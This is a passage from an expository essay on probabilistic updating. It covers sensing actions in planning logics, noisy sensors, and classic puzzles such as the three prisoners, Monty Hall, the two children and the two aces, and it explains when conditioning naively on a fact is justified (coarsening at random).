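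Willer also concludes that modus ponens, the rule that allows B to be inferred from A and "if A, then B", is not valid. The example does not seem to require this, at least if the speaker accepts a conditional only when its conditional probability is high. When he discovers the deception, the probability that he does not believe she is deceiving him, given that she is, falls from 99% to zero. He therefore gives up the conditional when he learns that its first half is true, and never has both premises needed for the absurd conclusion.

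### Sensing as an action with a precondition

Researchers who write planning programs need a formal description of what an agent will know after it looks. Many of them use the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions starting from some initial state. The agent considers certain situations possible, and it knows whatever is true in all of them. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, credit Robert Moore with the first formal account of sensing, which Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque later adapted. Son and Baral simplify its central rule to this:

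K(do(sense, s′), do(sense, s)) if and only if K(s′, s) and f(s′) = f(s)

Here s is the actual situation, f is the fact being sensed, K(s′, s) means that the agent considers s′ possible when it is in s, and do(sense, s) is the situation that results from sensing in s. Under this rule, the agent keeps the possibilities in which f has the same truth value as in s and discards the others.

For the cellar, this gives the logical counterpart of naive conditioning. When there is a leak, sensing it leaves both "leak, lamp on" and "leak, lamp off" possible, so the agent still does not know whether the lamp is on. The rule is correct for a sensing action that always works. Son and Baral write such actions as "a determines f". Researchers still use this notation, which is part of mA*, the most widely accepted language for planning with several agents who have beliefs about one another, according to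 *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025).

Son and Baral give sensing actions preconditions, so that an agent can perform them only in some states. In their example, an agent has to disarm a bomb, which will explode if the agent tries this while a special lock is off. The agent can look at the lock only if the bomb has not exploded. After looking, it discards the states that disagree with what it saw and those in which it could not have looked. If the agent tries to disarm the bomb without knowing the position of the lock, and finds that it can still look, it can discard the state in which the bomb exploded. It then knows that the lock was on before it considers what it sees.

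The same method gives the right answer when the caretaker sees a leak. If looking requires the lamp to be on, a successful look eliminates every state in which the lamp is off. But the method gives no answer when the lamp is off, because looking is then not executable and Son and Baral leave its result undefined. Darkness therefore cannot count as evidence of a leak.

Forth and Shanahan, in *Indirect and Conditional Sensing in the Event Calculus*, use a similar precondition in a logic that tracks which facts hold at each moment. An agent can sense a fact only at times when it is observable. They study how the agent can infer the facts it can't observe. In one example, an electronic gate has two inputs, and its output is active only if both inputs are. The agent cannot observe the output, so it senses one input. If that input is inactive, the output must be too, and the agent can stop. Otherwise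 it has to sense the second input. Similarly, a caretaker whose picture is dark might learn about the leak from a water meter.

Huang and colleagues add the stricter requirement that the rover must already know the preconditions hold before it begins a sensing action. Success then reveals nothing new about them. A caretaker who follows this rule checks the lamp before looking for a leak. Finding the lamp on lowers the probability of a leak from 20% to 5/65, or about 8%. If she then sees a leak, she can condition on the leak alone and get every answer right, because she has already taken the lamp into account. The rule also makes some facts impossible to learn. For example, the rover needs permission from Earth for certain irreversible steps and must ask early enough to receive the reply before Earth sets. If it is too late to ask, the rover cannot find out whether mission control would have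 agreed.

### Sensing as an action with a variable outcome

A model can also let the caretaker look in any state and make the result depend on the state. The situation calculus does this with SF(a, s), a predicate that Levesque introduced. It is true when the sensor for action a returns the value 1 in situation s (*Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, 2012). For the cellar alerts, SF is true when there is a leak and the lamp is on, and false otherwise.

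Belle (2020), in *Logic, Probability and Action*, gives the corresponding update rule. The agent keeps a situation if it already considered it possible, the action could have taken place there, and the sensor would have returned the value it actually returned. An alert leaves only the first row of the table, while no alert leaves the other three, which are the states used to calculate 3/19. This treatment therefore covers failure as well as success. To represent a caretaker who can recognise darkness, the designer adds a second sensing action that detects whether the lamp is on.

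Preconditions and SF are compatible, and *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses both. It also assumes that sensing makes an agent more certain about the world, which is true in the sense that the set of possible situations never grows. But sensing can still make the agent less certain about a particular proposition. For example, a dark picture reduces the four possibilities to two but brings the probability of a leak closer to 1/2.

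In either approach, the model must distinguish the state of the lamp from what the agent knows about it. Goldman and Boddy make this point in *Conditional Actions, Context Dependent Actions and Information Gathering*, against planners in which an action's effects depend on conditions that may be unknown. The distinction also determines which plans count as correct. In *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, Levesque (1996) defines a correct plan as a program that the robot knows from the outset will lead to its goal. If the goal is to find out whether the cellar is leaking, looking once does not meet this standard, but bringing a waterproof torch and then looking does. Goldman and Boddy point out that an agent can sometimes reach its goal without knowing the state. If one of two packages contains a bomb, and any attempt to inspect them will set it off, the agent can submerge both.

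### Probabilities and noisy sensors

*Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution* (Draper, Hanks and Weld) describes C-BURIDAN, a planning program that attaches probabilities to outcomes that vary with the state. Each action has several possible consequences, each with a triggering condition and a probability. The designer sorts the consequences into classes that the agent can tell apart and labels each class, for example "ok" or "bad". The agent learns only the label. If "darkness" and "dry floor" share a label in the cellar, the probability of a leak after that label is 3/19. If they have separate labels, the probability is 3/7 after the label for "darkness" and zero after the label for "dry floor".

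The main example is a factory robot that has to paint a part, then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. 30% of parts are flawed, and at the start the flawed parts are exactly the ones with a visible blemish. When the robot inspects a blemished part, it gets "bad" 90% of the time and "ok" 10% of the time. An unblemished part always gives "ok". Before painting, "ok" lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to 3/73, or about 4%.

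Painting covers the blemish 95% of the time but does not repair the flaw. If the robot inspects the part after trying to paint it, "ok" lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 29%, because the robot has changed the state on which the sensor depends. C-BURIDAN accounts for this by putting the inspection first. Its plan succeeds with probability 0.9215, compared with 0.665 for a plan that paints and ships every part without inspecting it.

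Bacchus and colleagues build a more general model on the situation calculus. They describe sensing a position as one of many primitive actions, such as "reading 11 when the true position is 10". The agent knows the reading but not the true position, so it cannot tell apart the actions that share a reading. After a reading, the agent multiplies the weight of each possible situation by the probability of getting that reading there, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

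In one of their examples, a robot gives probability 1/2 to position 10 and 1/8 each to positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor gives the true position half the time, a position one unit too high a quarter of the time, and one unit too low a quarter of the time. The sensor reads 11. If the robot conditioned on being at 11, it would become certain of that position. Conditioning on the reading instead gives the correct probabilities, which are 4/7 for position 10, 2/7 for 11 and 1/7 for 12, so 10 is still the most likely position. A second reading of 11 makes positions 10 and 11 equally likely, at 4/9 each.

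The calculation matches the usual textbook use of Bayes' theorem, which Bacchus and colleagues say typically relies on two assumptions. The first is that the world does not change during the observation. A post-mortem on a cow killed for the purpose violates this assumption, and Draper and colleagues mention a blood test that may affect the patient. The second is that conditioning on a value is the same as conditioning on the event of observing it. The model requires neither assumption, because the probability of a result can depend on any feature of the situation. For example, Bacchus and colleagues describe a robot that moves less accurately on a slippery floor, and Belle suggests a sensor that is less accurate in the cold. Bacchus and colleagues write that they know of no other formalism that can express such errors, although Draper and colleagues had already let a sensor's accuracy depend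 on the state of the world.

A noisy version of the cellar camera shows why the dependence matters. Suppose that, with the lamp on, the camera indicates 90% of leaks. In every other state it indicates a leak 5% of the time by mistake. One indication changes the weights as follows:

| State of the cellar | Prior | Chance of an indication | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, lamp on | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 |
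| Leak, lamp off | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| No leak, lamp on | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0300 |
| No leak, lamp off | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |

The products add up to 0.0925. The probability of a leak is 0.0525/0.0925, or about 57%, and the probability that the lamp is on rises from 65% to 81%.

A caretaker who ignored the lamp might describe the camera by its average performance. It indicates a leak on 26.25% of evenings with a leak and 5% of evenings without one. With these figures, she also gets a 57% probability of a leak. But if she applies the same 26.25% to both rows with a leak, her probability that the lamp is on falls to 47%.

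That mistake makes her probability of a leak wrong as soon as she looks again. Suppose that nothing in the cellar has changed, that the camera's errors on the two occasions are independent given the state of the cellar, and that the camera indicates a leak a second time. If she still uses the average, she gets 87%. The correct answer is 95%, because the first indication made it likely that the lamp was on, and the camera is much better at telling a leak from a dry floor when the lamp is on. As Bacchus and colleagues note, successive readings are independent given the true value if the chance of each reading depends only on that value.

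## Three prisoners, three doors, two children and two aces

The cellar camera could show a leak only when the lamp was on, but a person who reports facts can often choose among several true ones, as Eve did with her coins. The answers to four well-known puzzles depend on how the person makes that choice. In *Kings and Prisoners (and Aces)*, Sobel relates several of them to the advice that people who receive information should consider that they received it, and how. In *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, Neufeld and Finnestad (2021) show that the answer to each of the four can depend on how one reads the story.

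All four problems can be solved the same way, by listing everything the speaker might say in each possible state and how likely he is to say it, then conditioning on what he did say, which is E*. Making the list is usually the hard part, because the stories tend to leave those probabilities out.

### Three prisoners

Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and one will go free. Each is equally likely to go free, and the jailer knows who will. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one prisoner, either b or c, who will die. He argues that at least one of them will certainly die, so he will learn nothing about his own chances from the name. The jailer says "b".

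If a conditions on the fact that b will die, he and c are equally likely to go free, so his chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But as Grünwald and Halpern point out, his chance would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had said "c". So it seems he could have raised his chance to 1/2 without asking.

We can find the mistake by working out what the jailer would say in each state. He tells the truth and will not reveal a's fate. If b goes free, he has to say "c", and if c goes free, he has to say "b". If a goes free, he can say either, so let q be the probability that he says "b" in that state.

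| Who goes free | What the jailer says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | "b" | q/3 |
| a | "c" | (1 − q)/3 |
| b | "c" | 1/3 |
| c | "b" | 1/3 |

Two lines match what a heard, and he goes free in one of them:

**P(a goes free | jailer says "b") = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q)**

If the jailer chooses by tossing a fair coin, q is 1/2 and a's chance stays at 1/3. If the jailer avoids saying "b" whenever he can, q is 0, and a knows he will die if he hears "b". If the jailer says "b" whenever he can, q is 1 and a's chance rises to 1/2.

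So the naive answer is correct when q is 1. But in that case the jailer says "c" only if b is going free, so on hearing "c" prisoner a would know that he was going to die. In general, a's chance after hearing "c" is (1 − q)/(2 − q), and no value of q makes his chance 1/2 whichever name he hears. The jailer says "b" with probability (1 + q)/3 and "c" with probability (2 − q)/3. Weighted by these probabilities, a's chances after the two answers average q/3 + (1 − q)/3, which is 1/3 for every q, so one answer can raise his chance only if the other would lower it.

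*Probability and Ambiguity* (2024) gives a popular solution, in which b and c start with a combined chance of 2/3 and all of it passes to c once b is ruled out. The conclusion is correct if q is 1/2, but c's chance is 1/2 if q is 1, and 1 if q is 0. The argument does not take q into account. It relies on a's chance staying at 1/3, which is what needs to be proved.

Martin Gardner specified q when he presented the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1959. In his version, prisoner A asks the warden to name C if B has the pardon, to name B if C has it, and to toss a coin to choose between B and C if A has it. Many later versions omit the coin toss, and without it the answer is not determined.

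Shafer reverses the story, so that one prisoner will die and the guard tells Art that Carl will go free. The table has the same four lines, but q/(1 + q) is now Art's chance of dying. If Art conditions naively, that chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, so he seems to have harmed his prospects just by getting the guard to talk. Shafer adds that, strictly speaking, Art should also condition on having persuaded the guard, but avoids this by assuming that Art was sure to succeed. It would be enough to assume that the guard was equally willing to talk whoever was going to die. The answer would change if the guard were more willing to talk to a condemned man.

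### Three doors

The Monty Hall puzzle is named after the host of an American game show. Steve Selvin first published it in 1975, according to *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020), and it became famous in 1990, when a reader sent it to Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers the contestant door 2 instead. Vos Savant replied that the contestant should switch, because door 2 now has a 2/3 chance of hiding the car. Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* reports that the magazine received more than 10,000 letters, many from highly educated readers who insisted she was wrong.

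If the host must open an unchosen door and show a goat, the Monty Hall problem has the same structure as the prisoners' puzzle. The contestant's door, door 1, corresponds to prisoner a, the car to freedom, and opening door 3 to saying "b". Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. Once the host has opened door 3, staying wins with probability q/(1 + q) and switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q). Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2018) derive the same result in *Monty Hall problem revisited once more*.

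Vos Savant's 2/3 is the answer when q is 1/2. The mathematician Leonard Gillman thought she had mistakenly solved a different problem, in which the contestant has to decide before the host opens a door. Switching then wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which has probability 2/3 whatever q is. Coutinho and colleagues find this criticism unfair and believe she assumed an unbiased host. The reader's question describes a door that is already open, so her figure depends on an assumption that the question omits. Her advice to switch is sound even for a contestant who knows nothing about q, because switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which is never below 1/2.

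Now suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, or doesn't care. He opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and it happens to be door 3, with a goat behind it. In 600 games in which the contestant picks door 1, the car is behind each door about 200 times. The table gives the number of games in which the host opens door 3 and shows a goat.

| Where the car is | Must show a goat, no preference | Must show a goat, prefers door 3 | Opens door 2 or 3 at random |
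|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Door 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the car is behind door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the random host, the contestant gains nothing by switching. A goat was certain to appear if the car was behind door 1, but had only an even chance if the car was behind another door. Seeing the goat is therefore evidence that the first choice was right. A host who must show a goat gives no such evidence, since he can always find one.

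Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie explain the puzzle with a causal diagram, which Neufeld and Finnestad reproduce. Arrows run from the contestant's choice and from the car's location to the door the host opens. The choice and the location are independent, but once someone learns their shared effect, each becomes evidence about the other. If the contestant chooses door 1 and the car is behind door 2, the host can open only door 3, because he must avoid both the contestant's door and the car.

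The question in *Parade* also omits whether the host had to open a door. A stingy host might open one only when the contestant had already chosen the door with the car, and then anyone who accepted the offer to switch would lose. A solver who suspects this needs to add a line to the list for each state, to cover the case where the host makes no offer.

### Two children

Gardner's 1959 column also asked about a Mr Smith, who has two children, at least one of them a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Gardner answered 1/3. *Martin Gardner's Mistake* (Khovanova, 2011) recounts that he later corrected himself and wrote that the answer depends on how the information was obtained, but the original answer is still better known than the correction.

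Assume that a two-child family is equally likely to be boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy or girl-girl, in order of birth. Suppose someone picks such a family at random, asks the father, "Is there a boy?" and hears yes. This matches Eve's rule of revealing a head whenever she can, and the probability of two boys is 1/3. Suppose instead that a visitor meets one of the children, chosen at random, and it is a boy. This matches her rule of tossing the coin, and the probability of two boys is 1/2.

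A single formula covers these cases and many others. Let s be the chance that the observer gets the message "at least one boy" from a family with two boys, and r the chance of getting it from a family with one. Assume that a family with no boys never sends it. Mixed families are twice as common as those with two boys, so

P(two boys | message) = s/(s + 2r)

With the direct question, s and r are both 1. With a random child, s is 1 and r is 1/2. Khovanova adds two fathers whose habits make the answer certain. One likes to boast about his sons and would have said "two boys" if he could, so s is 0 and the other child must be a girl. The second father prefers to talk about a daughter if he has one, so r is 0 and both children must be boys. Hutchison's green light, with s equal to 1/2 and r equal to 1, gives 1/5 as before.

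Finding an everyday situation in which the answer is 1/3 takes some care. Neufeld and Finnestad mention one from the psychologist Ruma Falk, who suggested meeting the parents of boys in a scout troop. Suppose that every boy joins, and that 100 of the two-child families in a town have two boys and 200 have one. If each family sends one parent to a meeting, a parent picked at random has two sons with probability 1/3. But if a visitor picks a scout at random, the probability that his family has two boys is 1/2, because 200 of the 400 scouts have a brother.

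Surveys do not settle the matter either. Vos Savant and the puzzle writer Alex Bellos both ran surveys to support the answer 1/3. Neufeld and Finnestad reply that the surveys had the same structure as the calculation. A survey that counts every family with a boy exactly once should give about 1/3, but that result does not apply to a family that someone comes across by meeting one of its children.

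In *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) concluded from puzzles of this type that the probability space should represent both the outcome and the experiment that produced it. The sophisticated space does this, but Mr Smith's four kinds of family represent only the outcome.

### The boy born on a Tuesday

In 2010 Gary Foshee gave a very short talk at the Gathering for Gardner, a meeting in Gardner's honour. He said he had two children, one of them a boy born on a Tuesday, and asked for the probability that he had two boys. Many mathematicians answered 13/27.

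If somebody picks a father of two at random, asks him, "Do you have a son born on a Tuesday?" and hears yes, the probability that both children are boys is 13/27. Each child has 14 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday, so the pair has 196. Of these, 27 include at least one boy born on a Tuesday, and in 13 of those both children are boys.

The weekday matters because a father of two boys has two chances to say yes. He does so with probability 13/49, compared with 7/49 for a father of one boy. Two-boy families are half as common as mixed ones, so the odds on two boys are 13 to 14. If a proportion p of boys have the feature in the question, the odds are (2 − p) to 2. When p is 1, the probability of two boys is the familiar 1/3. As p gets smaller, the probability approaches 1/2. For a boy born in one particular hour of the week, it is 335/671, or about 49.9%. Falk explains that such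 a narrow description picks out one particular boy, which is much like meeting him in person.

If the father instead chooses one of his children at random and reports that child's sex and weekday of birth, the probability of two boys is 1/2. A father of two boys says "a son born on a Tuesday" with probability 1/7, and a father of one boy does so with probability 1/14. Khovanova also considers a father who must talk about a son and picks one at random if he has two. Both kinds of father then mention Tuesday with probability 1/7, so the answer is 1/3.

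Khovanova wonders why nobody argues about whether the other child was also born on a Tuesday. The same method gives a probability of 1/7 if the father is describing a random child. If he is answering yes to the direct question, the probability is 1/9, because both children were born on a Tuesday in 3 of the 27 cases.

Foshee volunteered this information and did not explain why he mentioned that child or that day, so Khovanova calls the problem under-defined. The columnist Keith Devlin, who had published the answer 13/27, corrected himself in his next column, as Gardner had.

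### Two aces

Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1965 article by John Freund and a 1985 article by Shafer for the two-aces puzzle. Shafer's version, as Neufeld and Finnestad describe it, uses four cards: the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades. A dealer shuffles them and deals two to a colleague. One of the six equally likely hands has both aces, so the prior probability of two aces is 1/6.

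The dealer can go on to learn about the hand in several ways. The table gives the expected counts for 60 deals.

| Hand | Deals | Says yes to "Do you have an ace?" | Says yes to "Do you have the ace of hearts?" | Names one of her aces at random, and it is hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aces | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ace of hearts only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ace of spades only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
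| No ace | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of two aces | 1/6 | 10/50 = 1/5 | 10/30 = 1/3 | 5/25 = 1/5 |

The last two columns concern the same fact, that the colleague has the ace of hearts. If the dealer asks whether she has that card, she is certain to say yes when she has both aces. If she instead names one of her aces at random, she says "spades" half the time when she has both, so hearing "hearts" is weaker evidence that she has both than a yes would be.

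*Drawing Two Aces*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this contrast as a choice between two arguments. One is that the questioner knows of the same ace in both situations, so the answer must be 1/3 in both. The post's readers say the mistake is to treat the knowledge as the same. The same three hands remain possible, but they are no longer equally likely. Crossing out the impossible hands is therefore enough only if the list also includes what the colleague would have said.

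The probability also depends on whether she picks from her aces or from all her cards. If she turns over a random card and it is an ace, the probability of two aces is 1/3, because a hand with only one ace shows it half the time. A reader of the same post gives a more extreme example. A player has 100 cards, and it is equally likely that all, exactly one or none of them are aces. If the player says yes to "Do you have an ace?", the probability that all are aces is 1/2. If somebody instead turns over one card at random and it is an ace, the probability is 100/101.

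Shafer also considers an unexpected remark. The dealer asks whether the colleague has an ace, and she says yes, then adds with a smile that she has the ace of hearts. Suppose she would have named a suit whichever ace she had, and let p be the chance that she names hearts if she has both. The probability of two aces is then p/(2 + p). This is 1/3 if she always prefers hearts, 1/5 if she has no preference, and zero if she always prefers spades. If she smiles and names a suit only when she has both aces, the probability is 1. The story doesn't give the dealer any way to choose between these assumptions.

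The same problem arises with larger packs. *The Paradox of the Second Ace*, a 2009 post on the blog TYWKIWDBI, gives a bridge version in which a player remarks, "I have an ace," and on a later hand, "I have the ace of spades." It gives the chance of more than one ace as 5359/14498 (just under 37%) in the first case and 11686/20825 (just over 56%) in the second. A 2012 Futility Closet post of the same title gives the same figures, but there somebody asks the player directly about each holding, and for those questions the figures are correct. If a player instead volunteers the suit of a random ace from her hand, the chance remains just under 37%, because no suit is special.

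The change of wording matters because philosophers have disagreed about a version with announcements. Dale's *On a Problem in Conditional Probability* discusses a problem of Copi's that uses four aces and four kings. A friend receives two cards. In one case he announces that he has an ace, and in the other that he has the ace of spades. Counting hands gives a probability of 3/11 for two aces in the first case and 3/7 in the second. Lynn Rose claimed that people usually solve the problem incorrectly. If the friend picks at random which ace to announce, 3/7 is indeed wrong, and the probability is still 3/11 after he names the ace of spades.

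### Why the proof by cases fails

With the four-card pack, a tempting argument puts the probability of two aces at 1/3 even if we learn only that the colleague has "an ace". She must have the ace of hearts or the ace of spades. If she has the ace of hearts, the probability of two aces is 1/3, and it is also 1/3 if she has the ace of spades, so it must be 1/3 in any case.

A proof by cases in probability is a weighted average:

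P(H|E) = P(C₁|E) × P(H|C₁) + P(C₂|E) × P(H|C₂)

This is valid when C₁ and C₂ do not overlap and together make up E. "She has the ace of hearts" and "she has the ace of spades" overlap because both are true when she has both aces. Given that she has an ace, each has a probability of 3/5, so the probabilities add up to 6/5. Using them as weights in the formula gives 3/5 × 1/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 2/5, twice the correct answer, because it counts the hand with both aces twice. The tempting argument gets 1/3 instead by treating the weights as if they added up to 1.

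The argument works with cases that do not overlap. The dealer should therefore list the things he might hear, since he will hear only one of them. If he asks "Do you have the ace of hearts?", the colleague says yes with probability 3/5 and no with probability 2/5. The probability of two aces is 1/3 after a yes and zero after a no, so the weighted average is 1/5. If she names a random ace instead, she is equally likely to say hearts or spades, and the probability is 1/5 after either answer.

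The prisoner made the same mistake when he treated "b will die" and "c will die" as separate cases, since both are true if a goes free. *Using Bayesian reasoning to resolve probability paradoxes* finds the same double counting in a version with two coins, where one argument counts the outcome of two heads twice, once for each coin.

Khovanova uses the fallacy to argue against 13/27 as an answer to Foshee. An imaginary opponent, Jack, says that the answer is the same for any day of the week, and still 13/27 if the father mumbles the day. But then it should also be 13/27 if the father does not mention a day, and the probability that a man has two sons would depend on the number of days in a week. The seven possible reports ("I have a son born on a Monday" and so on) do not overlap if the father makes only one of them, but the seven facts do, because two of them are true if he has two sons born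 on different days.

### Protocols and reports

In 1985, Shafer used the two aces to argue that conditional probability needs a protocol. Shafer (2021) explains in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* that the old betting arguments justify conditioning on B only if a protocol had singled out B beforehand as something one might learn.

Shafer thinks of a protocol as a tree that branches whenever new information arrives. A person can be at only one point in the tree at a time, so most sets of possible worlds are not things he could learn. Suppose a visitor will find out the sex of the elder of two children and then the sex of the younger. There are four possible families and 16 sets of them, counting the empty set, but the tree has only seven points: the start, two after the first answer and four after the second. The visitor can calculate a probability conditional on "at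 least one boy", but there is no point in the tree at which he has learned exactly that.

Shafer thinks the defence from total evidence already requires a protocol, since the model must then specify what a person might learn at each point. He considers it deceptive to leave this requirement implicit, because once it is explicit, people can see that they often cannot meet it. To account for the smiling colleague, for example, the dealer would need probabilities for every remark she might volunteer and every expression that might go with it.

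Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* puts the remedy in a form that is easy to build into a model. Neufeld and Finnestad present it using the prisoners. Let F be the proposition that prisoner a goes free, and B the proposition that b does not. If F is true, B is certain, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(F|B) = 1 × (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

Pearl adds a separate variable, B′, for the guard's report that b will not go free. F does not entail B′, because the guard might have named c. If he chooses between them at random,

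P(F|B′) = (1/2) × (1/3) / (1/2) = 1/3

B′ is another name for E*. Having a separate symbol makes it harder to write 1 where 1/2 belongs, but it doesn't determine the value 1/2. That value is q, which can't be derived from a model that has a variable for the report but no information about the guard's habits.

For this reason some philosophers doubted that the puzzles have solutions. N. M. L. Nathan complained in 1986 that Bar-Hillel and Falk had applied mathematics to ambiguous stories, and wanted people to check that a problem has a unique formal solution before trying to solve it. In *How to solve probability teasers* (1989), Bar-Hillel replied that real-life problems seldom come in a form that has a unique solution, and that Nathan had said little about how to put them into that form.

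Nathan's complaint is fair for Mr Smith and for Foshee, whose stories are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. It is less fair for the game show, where the contestant should switch for every value of q below 1, provided that the host had to open another door and show a goat. Even when some of the probabilities are missing, listing what the speaker would have said shows which ones the answer depends on. It also suggests what to ask. The dealer who wants to know about the ace of hearts can ask for it by name, so that a colleague who answers truthfully has no choice about what to say.

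## When conditioning on the fact alone gives the right answer

If a dealer asks whether his colleague has the ace of hearts and she says yes, he can condition on the fact that she has it. He cannot do this if she instead names one of her aces at random. Only the direct question satisfies coarsening at random (CAR), the condition that an observation is equally likely in every possible world compatible with it.

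### The naive space and the larger space

Grünwald and Halpern compare the naive space, which contains only the possible worlds, with the larger space of pairs (w, E), where w is the actual world and E is the observed fact. They assume that there are finitely many worlds, the observer makes a single observation, and the world does not change in the meantime. They also assume that the observation is reliable, so a pair (w, E) belongs to the larger space only if E is true in w.

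P(w) is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain w, so the larger space determines the probabilities in the naive space. The reverse is not true, which is why the prisoners' story is not enough to determine the answer.

A message can specify a set of worlds implicitly. For example, hearing the jailer say that b will die amounts to observing that either a or c will go free.

Conditioning in the larger space always gives the right answer, but the space can be hard to build. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer that tracks which of 100 people have a disease and receives messages such as "at least seven people have the disease". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, or about 10³⁰, and a designer would need the probability of every possible message in each one. People also often learn what the larger space should contain only after the message arrives. So it is useful to know when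 conditioning in the naive space also gives the right answer.

### The condition and its equivalent forms

Suppose that the process reports E with positive probability. CAR holds for E if

**P(E\*|w) = P(E\*|w′) for all worlds w and w′ in E that have positive probability**

The name comes from dividing an observation into two stages. Nature first picks a world, and then a mechanism replaces it with a coarser description, a set of worlds containing the actual one. Under CAR, a particular description is equally likely in every world that fits it.

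Grünwald and Halpern take from a 1997 paper by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins a theorem that this condition is equivalent to each of the following:

- P(w|E\*) = P(w|E) for every world w in E.
- P(E\*|w) = P(E\*|E) for every world w in E that has positive probability.
- Given that E is true, whether w is the actual world is independent of whether the observer observes E, for every world w in E.

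The first statement means that naive conditioning gives the right posterior. To see why it follows from CAR, let c be the chance of observing E, which is the same in every world of E. The process never reports E outside E, so P(E\*) = c × P(E). By Bayes' theorem,

P(w|E\*) = P(E\*|w) × P(w) / P(E\*) = c × P(w) / (c × P(E)) = P(w) / P(E)

and this is P(w|E). For the converse, suppose that P(w|E\*) equals P(w)/P(E) for every w in E. Bayes' theorem then gives

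P(E\*|w) = P(w|E\*) × P(E\*) / P(w) = P(E\*) / P(E)

The right-hand side does not depend on w, so the chance of observing E is the same in every world in E. Naive conditioning therefore gives the right probability for every world if and only if CAR holds.

The constant c can be small. A process that reports E with a probability of only one in a thousand satisfies CAR for E if that probability is the same in all the worlds where E is true. Persistence is the special case in which c is 1.

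An observer who cares about only one hypothesis can sometimes condition on the fact alone even when CAR fails. The caretaker could do this if leaks had no effect on the lamp and she only wanted to know where the water came in.

CAR can also hold for one observation and fail for another. One example is the porter who checks the desks only when a coin lands heads and who leaves the only notes. A note has a chance of 1/2 whether one or both are away, so CAR holds for the note. It fails for an empty desk, which is certain if neither is away and has a chance of 1/2 otherwise. An empty desk is compatible with all three states, so someone who conditions naively on it stays 30% confident that neither is away. The right figure is 0.3/0.65, or about 46%.

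Jaeger distinguishes a local version of the condition, which concerns only the observation actually made, from a global version, which covers every observation the process can produce. The local version is enough for somebody who has just read a note, but adopting naive conditioning as a general policy requires the global one. From here on, CAR means the global version unless stated otherwise.

### Facts that never overlap

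Grünwald and Halpern prove that CAR holds for every probability distribution if and only if no two of the facts the process can report are ever true together.

One half of the proof is immediate. If the facts never overlap, then E is the only fact the process can report in any world where E is true, so the chance of observing E is 1 in every such world.

For the other half, suppose that two of the facts, E₁ and E₂, are both true in some world w₀, and label them so that E₁ is also true in some world where E₂ is false. Suppose also that w₀ has positive probability, and that the process always reports E₂ in w₀ but sometimes reports E₁ elsewhere. Once the observer observes E₁, w₀ is impossible, but naive conditioning on E₁ still gives it positive probability. So if facts overlap, some distribution violates CAR.

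The result applies when the dealer asks about the ace of hearts by name, because a truthful yes and a truthful no are never both possible. He doesn't need to know anything about his colleague's preferences. The result also applies to a caretaker who looks at the picture from the cellar and can tell darkness from a dry floor, because she sees exactly one of a leak, a dry floor and darkness. She can condition naively on what she sees if her worlds include the state of the lamp.

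### The jailer cannot satisfy the condition

When facts overlap, CAR may still hold for particular probabilities. With only two overlapping facts, it can hold only in degenerate cases, and the three prisoners problem shows why.

The jailer can report that b will die, which is true if a or c goes free, or that c will die, which is true if a or b goes free. If c goes free, he has to say "b". So if CAR holds for "b", he must also always say "b" when a goes free, because that world is compatible with the same report. He then never says "c" when a goes free, but he has to say it when b goes free. The chance of "c" is therefore 0 in one of the worlds compatible with it and 1 in the other, so CAR cannot hold for both answers. Unlike the earlier calculation of a's chances, this proof does not use the prior probabilities, so it holds whatever each prisoner's chance of a pardon is, as long as all three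 chances are positive.

Grünwald and Halpern extend the argument to any two facts E₁ and E₂ that the process reports with positive probability. Suppose the probability that both are true is greater than 0 but less than 1. Then in some world of positive probability only one of them is true, say E₁, and the process is certain to report E₁ there. By CAR, it must also be certain to report E₁ wherever both are true, so it never reports E₂ in those worlds. But it does report E₂ in some other world where E₂ is true, and this contradicts CAR for E₂.

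The remaining possibilities are that the facts are never true together or that both are certain from the start. In the second case, the process can choose between them with any bias that is the same in every world. Neither report then changes the observer's beliefs about the world, and naive conditioning on a certainty doesn't change them either.

Jaeger turns the idea into a test that needs no numbers. The test uses a list, for each world, of the facts that the process might report there. CAR fails if one world's list contains everything on another's and at least one more fact. Under CAR, the process has the same chance of reporting a fact in every world where that fact is true. The chances on each world's list must add up to 1, but if those on the shorter list do, those on the longer list add up to more than 1. For the prisoners, the list is "b" if c goes free, and "b" and "c" if a does,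 so CAR fails.

The porter's case also fails the test. His list contains only the empty desk when neither secretary is away, but both a note and an empty desk when at least one is. More generally, CAR fails when the observer treats silence as no information and the process must be silent in some worlds but can be either silent or informative in others.

### Three facts, two of them true

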